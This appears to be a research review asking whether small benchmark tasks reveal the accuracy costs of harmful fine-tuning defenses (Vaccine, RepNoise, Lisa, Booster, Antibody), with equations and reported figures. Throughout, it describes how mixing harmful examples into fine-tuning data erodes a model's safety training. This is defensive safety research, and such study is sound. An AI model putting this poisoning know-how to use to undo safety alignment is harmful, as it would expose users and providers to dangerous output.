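# Do small benchmark tasks show what harmful fine-tuning defenses cost in professional use?

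## Harmful fine-tuning and how defense papers keep score

Harmful fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on data that contains harmful examples. It weakens the model's safety behavior, so the model starts to answer dangerous requests it used to refuse. The problem mainly affects companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, because they train their own models on data that strangers submit. Since early 2024, researchers have published dozens of defenses, which are changes to training, or to the weights afterwards, meant to keep a model safe through fine-tuning.

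A defense is only worth having if the customer's model still learns the task it is being fine-tuned for. Most papers check this on a few small public benchmarks, which involve classifying the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news stories by topic, or solving grade-school arithmetic problems. Customers often want a model for professional work instead, such as drafting clinical notes or reviewing contracts. It is unclear whether the benchmarks show how much a defense would reduce performance on that work, and the answer depends a good deal on what the published scores measure.

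### The service and the threat

OpenAI and Mistral sell fine-tuning. The customer uploads prompts with the answers it wants, and the provider trains a model on them. The provider keeps the trained model on its own servers and gives the customer access over the internet. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides the provider's training into two stages. In the alignment stage, the provider teaches a pre-trained model to refuse harmful requests, which it does once for all customers. In the fine-tuning stage, it trains that aligned model on one customer's data.

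Both stages can use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which takes a prompt x and a target answer y and adjusts the model's weights to make y more probable. It minimizes −Σ log π(yₗ | x, y₍₁…ₗ₋₁₎), summed over the words or word-pieces of the answer. Providers could in principle repeat the alignment stage after each customer's job. According to Huang and colleagues, this would take too much computation, and it might also undo some of what the customer paid for.

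In the standard threat model, a customer sends the provider n examples. A share p is harmful, and the rest are ordinary examples of the downstream task, the harmless task the customer wants the model to learn. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.1, there are 100 harmful examples and 900 harmless ones, and the provider cannot easily tell them apart. The customer may have included the harmful examples on purpose or without noticing. The survey treats accidents as more common but sabotage as more worrying, since the provider hosts the model and is responsible for its output.

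In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, on a film-review task with no defense in place. With no harmful examples in the data, a classifier flagged 1.3% of the model's answers to harmful questions as unsafe. At p = 0.1 it flagged 33.7%, and at p = 0.2 it flagged 61.7%. Accuracy on the film reviews was nearly the same in those two harmful runs (93.12% and 92.89%), so a customer who checked only its own task would not have noticed the rise in unsafe answers.

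These settings have become a convention. One group at Georgia Tech wrote the survey, the Booster paper and an earlier defense paper, *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024), and later papers have largely copied the group's setup. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) keeps n = 1,000 and raises p to 0.2. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) keeps p = 0.1 and n = 1,000 and adds a coding task. The stated settings need some checking, because *Vaccine* gives p = 0.1 as its default, but the film-review figures in its comparison across datasets match its run at p = 0.05.

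### The two scores

A good defense must keep the model's answers safe after fine-tuning and let the model learn the customer's task about as well as it would have without the defense. A stricter version of the second requirement, called trainability, is that the model also learns about as fast. Defense papers score safety and task learning separately.

The harmful score (HS) measures safety after fine-tuning. Researchers ask the model a set of harmful test questions, and HS is the percentage of its answers that a classifier flags as unsafe, so lower is better. The Vaccine paper uses 500 questions, the Booster paper 1,000 and the Antibody paper 699. All three use the moderation model released with BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, while Zhang and colleagues use Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta. Two classifiers can disagree about the same answer, so the same HS in two papers may not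 mean the same level of safety.

Papers sometimes even use different scales for the harmful score. In *GradShield* (2026), it is the average rating GPT-4.1 gives the answers, from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A score of 4 on that scale means safety has nearly collapsed, whereas a 4 in the Booster paper means that four answers in a hundred were unsafe.

Fine-tune accuracy (FA), the measure of usefulness, is the model's score on the downstream task's test set after fine-tuning. Higher is better. Three of the four usual tasks have an answer key, so a program can grade them by matching text. The examples below are invented.

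| Task | Example input | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SST2 (film-review sentiment) | "A slow, shapeless film that wastes two fine actors." | negative |
| AGNEWS (news topic) | "Shares in the airline fell 6 percent on Tuesday after it cut its profit forecast." | Business |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each. She sells 30 rolls and divides the rest equally among 6 bags. How many rolls are in each bag?" | 3 |

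SST2 has two possible labels and AGNEWS has four (World, Sports, Business, Sci/Tech), so random guessing would be right about 50% and 25% of the time. On GSM8K the model writes out its reasoning, but only the final number counts toward the score.

AlpacaEval, the usual fourth task, has no answer key. It is a set of 805 general instructions of the kind people give a chatbot, and the training answers come from GPT-4. The Vaccine paper (Huang et al.) uses ChatGPT to judge the fine-tuned model's answers and defines "accuracy" as the win rate against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. A score of 50 means the judge rated the two models equally overall. The score doesn't measure how many answers are correct, and it would change with a different comparison model or judge.

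The undefended model's 45.67 in the Booster paper also looks like a win rate, since it matches 47.5 wins out of 104 prompts, with a tie counting as half a win. The Booster paper lists 122 test prompts, but the percentages only work out with 104, the number given in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025), which repeats the same rows. The Antibody paper also reports a win rate, with GPT-4 as judge. Zhang and colleagues instead have GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 10, then multiply the average by ten. All of these numbers appear in a column headed FA, and several papers average that column across the four tasks, which mixes three accuracies with a judge's preference.

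The test sets are also small enough for chance to affect the scores. An accuracy of 93% on SST2's 872 test sentences has a standard error of about 0.9 points, as does an HS of 10 on 1,000 questions. For a win rate on 104 prompts, the standard error is nearly 5 points. These figures exclude variation between training runs, which few papers measure. Nguyen and colleagues average three runs on most tasks but use only one on AlpacaEval, to save on fees for the judge. A gap of half a point between two defenses on SST2 is therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other.

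### LoRA and the baseline

Almost all of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. LoRA replaces a d × d weight matrix W with W + (α/r)BA, where B is d × r, A is r × d, and r is much smaller than d. Only A and B change in training; α is a fixed scaling factor. In Llama2-7B, an attention matrix has d = 4,096 and therefore about 16.8 million entries. At r = 32, the value used in the Booster paper, A and B together have 262,144 entries, or 1.6% as many.

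Huang and colleagues say they use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) because their resources are limited, and they ran every Vaccine experiment on an A100, a data-center graphics card. They train one pair of matrices to teach refusals, fold it into the model, then train a new pair on the customer's data. In the Booster paper's default setting, this second round is 20 passes over 1,000 examples in batches of ten, or 2,000 small updates.

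Researchers compare a defended model with the SFT baseline, a model that they align by ordinary supervised fine-tuning and then train on the customer's data with no defense. They measure the defense's loss in usefulness as the baseline's FA minus the defended model's FA. Zhang and colleagues call the baseline the worst-case reference, which is a fair description for safety. For usefulness, the baseline is neither the worst case nor the best, so the comparison can understate the loss.

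The Vaccine paper reports the missing comparison, a model that never went through alignment. On GSM8K that model scored 27.8, the SFT baseline 23.4 and the Vaccine model 22.4. The Vaccine model is therefore one point below the baseline but 5.4 points below the unaligned model, and most of that 5.4-point drop comes from alignment rather than the defense.

A defended model can even score higher than an undefended one. When the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, the SFT baseline in the Booster paper scored 81.54% on SST2 and the Booster model scored 92.89%. Huang and colleagues conjecture that ordinary alignment had overfitted the baseline, making it prone to refuse harmless prompts. If so, the 11-point gap reflects a flaw in the baseline at least as much as a merit of the defense.

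### The frontier

With two scores, "better" is not always defined. One defense dominates another if it is at least as good on both HS and FA and strictly better on one. The frontier is the set of HS–FA pairs a method can reach where neither score improves unless the other worsens. Here is an invented case:

| | HS (lower is better) | FA (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT baseline | 40 | 92 |
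| Defense A | 5 | 84 |
| Defense B | 11 | 90 |

Defense A lowers accuracy by 8 points, while Defense B lowers it by only 2 but lets through about twice as many unsafe answers. Neither is better on both measures, so the choice depends on how much a provider minds each kind of loss. For AGNEWS, *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) averages accuracy and the share of answers that are not harmful. On that measure A gets (84 + 95)/2 = 89.5 and B gets (90 + 89)/2 = 89.5, so the average hides the difference between them.

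Now suppose A has a strength setting, and at a weaker setting it reaches HS 10 and FA 91, which beats B on both scores. B looked gentler only because A's strength was set high. Most papers publish only one pair of scores per defense, so readers can't rule this out.

Real pairs of this kind are easy to find. On GSM8K, Nguyen and colleagues report a harmful score (HS) of 9.06 and a fine-tuning accuracy (FA) of 16.27 for Booster, compared with an HS of 1.24 and an FA of 15.07 for their own method.

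Researchers had often measured the missing points. For their comparison, Huang and colleagues tried five strengths of Vaccine and four of Lisa, another defense, but their main tables report only one strength of each. The tables do list many HS–FA pairs per defense, at different values of p and n, but these come from varying the attack while holding the defense fixed, so they do not trace a frontier.

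The Vaccine paper, one of the exceptions, varies the defense's strength, ρ, on SST2. Raising ρ from 1 to 5 lowered HS from 54.4 to 46.2 and accuracy by 1.6 points. Raising it from 5 to 10 lowered HS by only 2.0 more points and accuracy by another 3.8. Accuracy fell roughly ten times as much per point of HS reduction in the second step, although a 2-point change in HS is within the noise with 500 test questions.

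Not every setting works this way. In the Booster paper, the defense stopped working past a certain strength, and the failure was not visible in SST2 accuracy. Raising the main strength parameter from 20 to 100 increased HS from 5.2 to 77.2 but changed accuracy by 0.12 points.

### What it would mean for a small task to predict the cost

Professional fine-tuning means training a model for real work in a field such as medicine, law, finance or security. The question is whether the amount a defense lowers performance on a small standard task predicts how much it lowers performance in professional work. The drop for a defense D on a task T is c(D, T) = FA(SFT baseline, T) − FA(D, T), with the starting model, p and n held fixed.

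Holding the starting model and implementation fixed matters. Lisa lowered the SST2 score by 0.8 points in the Booster paper, which used Llama2-7B, and by 17.9 points in the SLDR paper, which used the newer Llama 3.1. The two papers used the same p and n but different implementations.

A small task could predict how much a defense lowers scores on professional tasks. A provider needs that prediction to decide whether to use a defense at all. If D lowers the score on AGNEWS by one point, it should lower the score on medical data by about one point, or by some known multiple of that. This claim has to be worded carefully because a one-point drop is a larger loss on some tasks than on others. In the Booster paper, Lisa lowered the GSM8K score by 3.2 points from a baseline of 15.2, about a fifth of the model's measured ability.

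Alternatively, the small task could predict only how defenses rank. If defense A reduces performance less than defense B on the small task, it should also do so on the professional one. This is a weaker requirement. Losses of 1 and 2 points on news topics might become 10 and 25 on contracts, and a provider choosing between the two defenses based on the small task would still choose correctly. However, the defenses must differ on the small task by more than noise.

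The remaining possibility is that a small task predicts how fast accuracy falls as a provider turns a defense up, and at what point further safety starts to require large losses in accuracy. A provider that tunes a defense on SST2 before applying it to a bank's data relies on this, perhaps without noticing. The ranking of defenses at default settings could be the same on both tasks even if the shape of this curve were different. For example, ρ = 5 might sit just before the steep part of the curve on film reviews and well past it on financial documents. Testing for this requires measuring accuracy and safety at a range of defense strengths on both kinds of task, and few such measurements have been published even for small tasks.

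## How Vaccine, RepNoise, Lisa and Booster work, and where each could slow learning

A defense's training formula gives some idea of which tasks it should slow down, even where nobody has measured the cost. Later papers keep comparing themselves with four defenses from 2024. Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster change the alignment stage, so every customer starts from the altered model. Lisa changes the fine-tuning stage and acts on each customer's training run. (Some other defenses, such as SafeLoRA, repair the weights after the customer's training has finished.)

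An alignment-stage defense can only change the point from which the customer's training starts. Enough training will move the model away from that point, so the protection and any slowdown in learning should fade together. Lisa acts until the last step of training, so any slowdown it causes should last as long as its protection.

These are predictions from simplified pictures of training, as are the other cost arguments below, and only measurements can confirm them.

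The formulas use three losses: f is the loss on alignment data, which pairs harmful questions with safe answers; h is the loss on harmful data, where the answers comply; and g is the loss on the customer's own data. The gradient of a loss, written ∇, points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and its length ‖∇‖ measures how steep the rise is. Training moves the weights w the opposite way. Two Greek letters have different meanings across the papers. ρ is the size of a disturbance in Vaccine and the strength of a penalty in Lisa, while α is a step length in Booster and the weight of a loss term in RepNoise.

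| Method | Stage it changes | Safety data the provider needs | Hours to align Llama2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SFT | none | safe answers | 0.54 |
| Vaccine | alignment | safe answers | 1.06 |
| RepNoise | alignment | safe and harmful answers | 2.69 |
| Lisa | fine-tuning | safe answers | 0.54 |
| Booster | alignment | safe and harmful answers | 1.86 |

The times come from the Booster paper, which ran all five on the same task.

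### Vaccine

Each layer of a language model turns every word-piece into a list of numbers, called its hidden embedding, and passes it to the next layer. In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on partly harmful data and measured how far the embeddings of the alignment data moved. They moved further when the fine-tuning data contained more harmful examples. In one run, the movement began to accelerate around step 1,000, and the alignment loss began to rise around step 1,500. Huang and colleagues call this movement harmful embedding drift and conjecture that it breaks the model's safety.

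The algebra behind the idea is short. A layer with weights W turns an input x into Wx. Fine-tuning adds some change ΔW, and the output becomes Wx + ΔWx. For the layers above, the extra term has the same effect as a disturbance added to the embedding. Vaccine therefore adds disturbances during alignment and trains the model to give safe answers in spite of them:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of f(w, ε) ]

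Here ε contains one disturbance per layer. The inner maximization is a search for the most damaging disturbance with total length at most ρ, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to withstand it.

Vaccine runs each batch through the model twice per training step. The first pass computes the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to the embeddings in every layer. Vaccine then sets the disturbance in layer l to ρ∇ₗf/‖∇f‖, where ‖∇f‖ is the length of the gradient across all layers together. For example, if two layers have one embedding value each, with gradients of 3 and 4, the total length is 5, so at ρ = 2 the disturbances are 1.2 and 1.6. The second pass adds these disturbances to the embeddings, and its gradient updates the weights.

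The direction of the disturbance matters a good deal. When Huang and colleagues used random noise, one setting gave a harmful score of 56.0 and an accuracy of 73.8% on film reviews. The gradient-based disturbance at ρ = 2 gave a lower harmful score, 49.0, and a higher accuracy, 93.6%.

For small ρ, the worst disturbance raises the loss by about ρ times the length of the embedding gradient. Vaccine therefore works roughly like ordinary alignment plus a penalty on how sensitive the model's safe answers are to changes in the embeddings.

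Vaccine could also slow the customer's training, because that training changes embeddings just as harmful fine-tuning does. Vaccine reduces the model's sensitivity to these changes on harmful questions, but all text goes through the same layers. If some of the insensitivity carries over to the customer's text, each update will change the model's answers less.

Suppose the carry-over halves the gradient of the customer's loss g. Under plain gradient descent with step size η, one small step lowers g by about η‖∇g‖², so early progress would be four times slower. The Vaccine experiments use AdamW, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the slowdown would be closer to twofold. If the model would normally master a task halfway through training, a twofold slowdown doesn't change its final score, because it still masters the task by the end. The slowdown does lower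 the final score on tasks where the model is still improving when training stops. Vaccine should therefore lower scores only slightly on tasks with two-way labels, and more on work that needs most of the training run.

The customer may also start from a weaker model. The Booster paper tested Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, on grade-school math after alignment but before fine-tuning. The model scored 13.8% after ordinary alignment and 9.5% after Vaccine. The alignment data contained no math, so Vaccine's effects seem to extend to harmless text.

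Vaccine's damage to task accuracy may also fade along with its protection. On film reviews, its accuracy rose from 92.6% with no harmful data to 95.0% with 20% harmful data (p = 0.2), while its harmful score rose from 42.4 to 56.6. Huang and colleagues suggest that the disturbances slightly damage performance on the customer's task, and that training on harmful data may undo this damage along with some of the safety.

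### RepNoise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, consider an attacker who has the weights and can train them freely, as anyone can with an open model. They argue that ordinary safety training leaves a model's harmful knowledge in place and merely routes around it, which is why a little fine-tuning brings it back. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove the information itself. Its loss has three parts:

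L = ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent

The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless text and is meant to preserve the model's abilities. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training raises this loss and makes harmful answers less probable.

The noise term measures how far the embeddings of harmful text are from random Gaussian noise. If the embeddings followed the same noise distribution for every harmful text, they would carry no information about the text, and later layers could not build a harmful answer from them. Rosati and colleagues estimate this distance with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares two samples of vectors and is close to zero when both could have come from the same distribution.

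At each step, RepNoise draws a harmless batch and a harmful batch. Both contain the same questions, with safe answers in the harmless batch and compliant answers in the harmful one, so RepNoise first masks the shared text in the harmful batch. At each layer, it then compares the embeddings with fresh noise and feeds them directly into the model's output layer to measure how well they predict the harmful answer. It averages both measurements over the layers and takes the logarithm of the prediction loss, called the ascent term, which could otherwise grow until it dominated the other terms.

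Raising a loss without limit is risky. When Huang and colleagues tried a similar term while designing Booster, the model collapsed into repeating a single word.

The RepNoise paper is unclear about how much the method relies on ascent. The formula puts α on the noise term and β on the ascent term, but the pseudocode swaps them. Rosati and colleagues report α = 1 and β = 0.001 for the main experiments, so noise dominates under the formula and ascent dominates under the pseudocode. The difference matters because they warn that ascent on harmful text can degrade a model's general command of language.

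The RepNoise paper also examines which layers the protection depends on. After an attack with 1,000 harmful examples, the undefended model scored 0.47 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and the RepNoise model scored 0.08. Freezing layers 20 to 31 during defense training raised the RepNoise score only to 0.10, but freezing the earliest layers raised it to 0.73. RepNoise therefore has to change the early layers, which process every customer's text.

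Rosati and colleagues do require that a defended model stay trainable on harmless data. They limit |t₁ − t₂|, the difference in how many training steps the defended and undefended models need to perform about equally well on that data. They tested trainability on five tasks that turn structured records, such as restaurant listings, into sentences, and found no loss of trainability.

But restaurant listings have little in common with the text that RepNoise scrambles, while a toxicologist's notes or an analysis of malware would share much of their vocabulary with harmful answers. The mask excludes only the text that the two paired examples share, mainly the question, so RepNoise still scrambles technical terms in the harmful answer. The stability term may not help much either, because the harmless text in the question-answering experiments consists of refusals and other safe answers to harmful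 questions, and a refusal to explain a poison contains very little pharmacology.

So how much RepNoise slows learning should depend more on the subject of the customer's data than on its difficulty. A model could learn a hard math task at normal speed but a simple task about drug doses more slowly. If so, tests on film reviews or grade-school math would not reveal the slowdown, however careful the measurements.

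It is unclear how far the scrambling spreads. Rosati and colleagues left some categories of harm out of the defense training and then attacked the model with them. For violence, the undefended model scored 0.52 and the RepNoise model only 0.09, so the effect extends to text the defense had not seen. But an attack using harmful questions from another dataset broke the defense. The scrambling may or may not affect legitimate medical or security text.

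### Lisa

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, began with a simple way of reminding a model of its safety training. During the customer's job, the provider alternates between K₁ steps on alignment data and K₂ steps on customer data. In their test on film reviews, ordinary fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 51.6. Alternating 500 steps of each lowered it to 46.0, but with 100 alignment steps for every 900 customer steps it was still 48.4. They found that the weights traveled further between switches when alignment got few steps, and they suspect that this "excess drift" is the cause. Lisa limits the drift with a penalty on distance:

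alignment steps: minimize f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_t‖²

customer steps: minimize g(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃‖²

Here w_t is the checkpoint at the end of the last customer stretch, and w̃ is the checkpoint at the end of the alignment stretch that followed. The defaults are K₁ = 100, K₂ = 900 and ρ = 1. A thousand steps take 8.3% longer than in ordinary fine-tuning and need about 3 GB more memory, and the provider bears this overhead for every customer.

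A model with a single weight shows what the penalty does to learning. Suppose alignment has left the weight at 0 and the customer's task is best solved at w = d, with loss g(w) = ½(w − d)². During the first customer stretch, Lisa minimizes

½(w − d)² + (ρ/2)w²

The derivative is (w − d) + ρw. Setting it to zero gives w = d/(1 + ρ). The table compares a task that needs a small move with one that needs a move five times as large.

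| Move the task needs (d) | Penalty (ρ) | Where the weight stops | Distance still missing | Customer loss left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.396 | 0.004 | 0.000008 |
| 2.0 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

At ρ = 1 both weights stop halfway to their targets, but the far task is left with 25 times as much loss as the near one. The difference in accuracy can be even greater. If the model answers correctly whenever its weight is within 0.5 of the target, it gets everything right on the near task and everything wrong on the far one. In a real model, the squared distances also add up over all the trainable weights. At ρ = 1, moving one weight by 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss, and moving a thousand weights by that much adds 5.

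The example so far covers only one stretch, but the checkpoint moves at every switch. If nothing pulled the weight back, its distance from the far task's target would halve with each customer stretch, from 2 to 1 to 0.5 and so on, and the penalty would only delay learning. The alignment steps do pull it back if safe answers need the weight to be near 0. With f(w) = ½w² and ρ = 1, each alignment stretch halves the weight, and the customer stretches on the far task end at 1, 1.25, 1.31 and eventually 1.33. The weight never comes within 0.5 of its target. On the near task it settles 0.13 away, which is close enough.

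The example overstates the conflict because its single weight has to serve both the customer's task and the safety training. In a large model, the two may depend largely on different weights. In real training, each stretch also stops after a fixed number of steps, usually well short of the minimum.

Even so, Lisa should hinder learning only a little when a small shift is enough, as when a model that already understands film reviews learns to answer "positive" or "negative". It should hinder learning more when the customer's data has to teach new knowledge or a long, unfamiliar kind of document. Huang and colleagues point out that an infinite ρ would return the aligned model, with almost no accuracy on the customer's task.

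Longer customer stretches should also slow learning more, because the penalty grows as the weights move away from the last checkpoint and resets only when the stretch ends. The Lisa paper's results roughly fit this. On grade-school math, accuracy was 18.7% with customer stretches of 100 steps, 14.3% with 900, and 4.2% with no alignment steps at all. On film reviews, the corresponding figures were 94.6%, 95.1% and 86.0%. The share of alignment steps changed between these runs too, so they don't isolate the effect of stretch length. Huang and colleagues do attribute the result without alignment steps to the penalty holding the weights near their starting point.

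All of this depends on ρ, which papers set very differently. The Booster paper ran Lisa at ρ = 0.01, a hundredth of the original default, after trying four values. In the one-weight example, the weight still covers 99% of the distance at that setting. In the Lisa paper's test on film reviews, the harmful score was 50.0 at ρ = 0.01 and 49.0 with no penalty, so the penalty had no measurable effect. The "Lisa" in the Booster paper's comparisons may therefore be little more than alternation, and its losses in accuracy probably come from the alignment steps rather than the distance penalty.

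Lisa's convergence proof requires ρ to exceed a bound on how quickly the gradient can change. The proof therefore guarantees convergence only for larger values of ρ, which also slow learning more.

### Booster

Booster returns to the alignment stage and simulates the attack there. Huang and colleagues minimize

f(w) + λ( h(w) − h(w − α∇h/‖∇h‖) )

The expression w − α∇h/‖∇h‖ gives the weights after one step of length α toward harmful answers, so the bracketed term is how much that step would lower the harmful loss. If the harmful loss is 3.0 before the step and 2.6 after it, the drop is 0.4, which adds 2.0 to the total loss at λ = 5. Training reduces this drop so that the model will later learn more slowly from real harmful examples.

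For a short step the drop is about α‖∇h‖, so Booster in effect penalizes the steepness of the harmful loss. Huang and colleagues note that other researchers have used similar gradient penalties to help models generalize. The exact update would need second derivatives, which are expensive to compute. Booster leaves them out and moves the weights against

∇f(w) + λ( ∇h(w) − ∇h(w′) )

where w′ stands for the weights after the simulated step. This takes three passes, one on a batch of alignment data and two on a batch of harmful data, before and after the simulated step. The defaults are λ = 5, α = 0.1 and 5,000 harmful examples. Far fewer examples can be enough: with 50 the harmful score after fine-tuning was 5.1, although with 20 it was 54.0.

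Booster protects a model by flattening the slope of the harmful loss around it, so a step of harmful fine-tuning lowers that loss only slightly. It does not make harmful text especially improbable. In 10,000 steps, ordinary alignment raised the harmful loss from 1.58 to 3.92, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. The Booster model refuses harmful questions after alignment, but by this measure it remains close to a model that would answer them.

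Rosati and colleagues derive RepNoise from a model of training in which larger gradients make harmful behavior harder to reach, whereas Booster trains for smaller gradients. Both defenses worked in their own papers' tests, so at least one of these explanations is probably incomplete, which is a reason to treat predictions drawn from them as tentative.

With that caution, Booster should slow a customer's training to the extent that the customer's gradients resemble harmful ones. An update that teaches a model to label news stories has little in common with one that teaches it to explain how to build a weapon. An update that teaches it to give long, detailed answers about drug interactions or software exploits is closer in both subject and form. Booster should therefore hinder learning most in fields close to the harmful data, and more for full written answers than for labels.

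On tasks far from those fields, Booster could even help learning. If ordinary alignment does make the SFT baseline refuse too readily, the customer's first updates go into undoing those refusals, and Booster leaves fewer to undo. A small task could then show a gain over the baseline even if Booster slowed learning in a pharmacist's model.

Tuning is also a problem, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The best λ and α differ between downstream tasks, but the provider has to set them during alignment, before any customer has arrived, and customers cannot change them afterwards. The defense fails if either is too large. For example, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the harmful score on film reviews from 8.3 to 72.4.

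### Newer defenses that weight the customer's examples

Two more recent defenses, Bayesian Data Scheduler from 2025 and Antibody from 2026, weight each of the customer's examples so that suspicious ones affect training less. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* introduces the scheduler, which raises an example's weight when its loss is below the weighted average and lowers it when the loss is above. With three equally weighted examples and losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5, the average is 0.7 and the third example loses weight. Harmful examples tend to have high losses because the model trains on alignment data at the same time, but a correct note on a rare disease could have a high loss too. Antibody begins with an alignment stage close to Booster's, in which λ adapts at every step. During fine-tuning, Nguyen and colleagues then weight each example by the probability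 the model assigns to the customer's answer compared with a stock refusal. As written, their formula compares the probabilities of whole answers, which favors short ones. One word-piece with probability 0.8 has a log-probability of −0.22, while 200 of them in a row have −44.6. In a batch that mixed one-word labels with long reports, the reports could end up with almost no weight unless the code corrects for length. In Nguyen and colleagues' own test on grade-school math, adding the weighting lowered accuracy by about two points, and a further safety term in the alignment stage recovered roughly half of the drop. Both designs should therefore impair learning most on customer data that is unusually hard or uneven in length, which is mostly missing from a benchmark made up entirely of short, similar answers.

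## The case for small standard tasks

The formulas behind these defenses point to losses that a benchmark of short, similar answers would mostly hide. Researchers still have good reasons to use such benchmarks, some stated in their papers and others suggested by their experiments.

### Answers a program can check

In an appendix to their survey, Huang and colleagues advise other researchers that the choice of fine-tuning task "depends on your financial condition". They suggest that groups with enough money follow the most cited papers and use AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, two sets of chat questions that require paying for GPT-4 as a judge. Other groups can use tasks that a program grades by matching text, such as SST2 and GSM8K. They offer this advice as personal opinion, based on their bitter experience of submitting papers, and not as a norm for the field.

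So the stated reason is the cost of grading. Huang and colleagues do not argue there that the cheap tasks resemble customers' work.

But the cost of grading does not rule out professional data. The same survey lists ChatDoctor, a medical dataset, among the possible downstream tasks. Researchers can score it with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the model's answer with those of a reference answer and needs no paid judge. However, "take 5 mg daily" and "take 50 mg daily" would probably have similar embeddings, so a dangerous mistake might barely lower the score. On GSM8K, an answer of 50 gets no credit if the correct answer is 5. This difference in grading seems a better argument for small tasks than the price of a judge.

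Judges also make papers harder to compare. On AlpacaEval, the undefended Llama2-7B scored 45.67 in the Booster paper by Huang and colleagues and 61.43 in the Antibody paper by Nguyen and colleagues. On AGNEWS, which has an answer key, it scored 85.9 and 85.4. The harmful ratio was 0.1 in the first paper and 0.2 in the second, but that is unlikely to explain why the gap is 16 points on AlpacaEval and only half a point on AGNEWS. Different judging arrangements probably explain most of the AlpacaEval gap.

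### Cheap runs

Training on small tasks is also fast. In the Booster paper, the customer's training run takes six minutes. Huang and colleagues compare five methods across five harmful ratios, five dataset sizes, four tasks and three models. Without repeats, that makes 70 fine-tuned models, or about seven hours of training, though the larger datasets and models would take longer. If each run took ten hours, as a job on a large collection of contracts might, the same comparisons would take one graphics card about a month.

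These runs are useful because they expose failures. Booster's harmful score was 3.8 with 500 customer examples and 50.9 with 2,500. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* tests higher harmful ratios than the Booster paper did, and reports a harmful score for Booster of 40.6 at p = 0.3 and 77.2 at p = 0.5. A single resource-intensive run at the default setting, where the score was 8.3, would have missed these failures.

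Quick fine-tuning helps much less with tracing the trade-off frontier. Each new strength of Booster needs a new alignment run, which takes 1.86 hours, before the six minutes of customer training. If the customer's training took an hour instead, the total time for each strength would rise from about 2.0 hours to 2.9, an increase of less than 50%. For alignment-stage defenses, computing time is therefore a weak reason for measuring the trade-off only on small tasks.

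### Numbers that other papers can reuse

Shared tasks let researchers compare a new defense with old ones without rerunning the old ones. Hu and colleagues explain that *Adaptive Defense* follows the Booster and Vaccine setups "to ensure fair comparison". Its baseline scores match the Booster paper's to two decimal places, so they were almost certainly copied from it.

Copying results from another paper can hide differences in setup. One of the comparison tables lists 1,000 alignment examples, but the Booster paper aligned its models on 5,000. The mismatch could affect accuracy as well as safety if the baseline overfits to the alignment data, as the Booster paper suggests.

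Seeing whether a second group gets the same numbers is a better check. Nguyen and colleagues' baseline scores differ from the Booster paper's, so they seem to have run the baselines themselves. The table compares the accuracy both papers report for Llama2-7B at the same values of p and n.

| Method | SST2, p = 0.2: Huang and colleagues | SST2, p = 0.2: Nguyen and colleagues | GSM8K, p = 0.1: Huang and colleagues | GSM8K, p = 0.1: Nguyen and colleagues |
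| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT baseline | 92.89 | 92.70 | 15.20 | 11.43 |
| Vaccine | 93.23 | 91.71 | 15.30 | 11.77 |
| Lisa | 92.32 | 92.51 | 12.00 | 9.60 |
| Booster | 93.35 | 92.59 | 17.10 | 16.50 |

On SST2 the two papers' scores agree to within about 1.5 points, but the order of the methods changes, with Vaccine second in one paper and last in the other. On GSM8K the scores differ by up to 3.8 points, but the order is the same, with Booster first, Vaccine level with the baseline, and Lisa last. The size of each effect varies more. Booster beat the baseline by 1.9 points in one paper and 5.1 in the other, while Lisa fell below it by 3.2 and 1.8 points respectively.

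A difference in training length may explain some of this. Huang and colleagues used batches of 10 examples, while Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 16, so their models received about 1,250 updates instead of 2,000. That would matter more on GSM8K if the models were still improving there when training stopped.

Sharing a task makes accuracy roughly comparable across papers, but not safety scores. On SST2 at p = 0.2, the undefended model's harmful score was 61.7 in the Booster paper and 36.3 in the Antibody paper. Even within the Booster paper, what appears to be a single configuration has a harmful score of 8.3 in one table and 4.0 in another, with accuracies of 93.23 and 93.46.

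### Trainability and the RepNoise test

Rosati and colleagues make the most careful argument for any particular set of small tasks in their RepNoise paper, because they chose their tasks by a rule. They set four conditions for a good defense. Resistance means an attack needs many training steps to succeed, and generalization means the defense also works against harmful examples that were not used to build it. The other two concern usefulness.

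Stability compares the models before the customer trains them. The defended model should score about as well as the undefended one on harmless tasks. Trainability compares what happens when the customer does train them:

min f(M*[t₁], D) ≈ min f(M[t₂], D), with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

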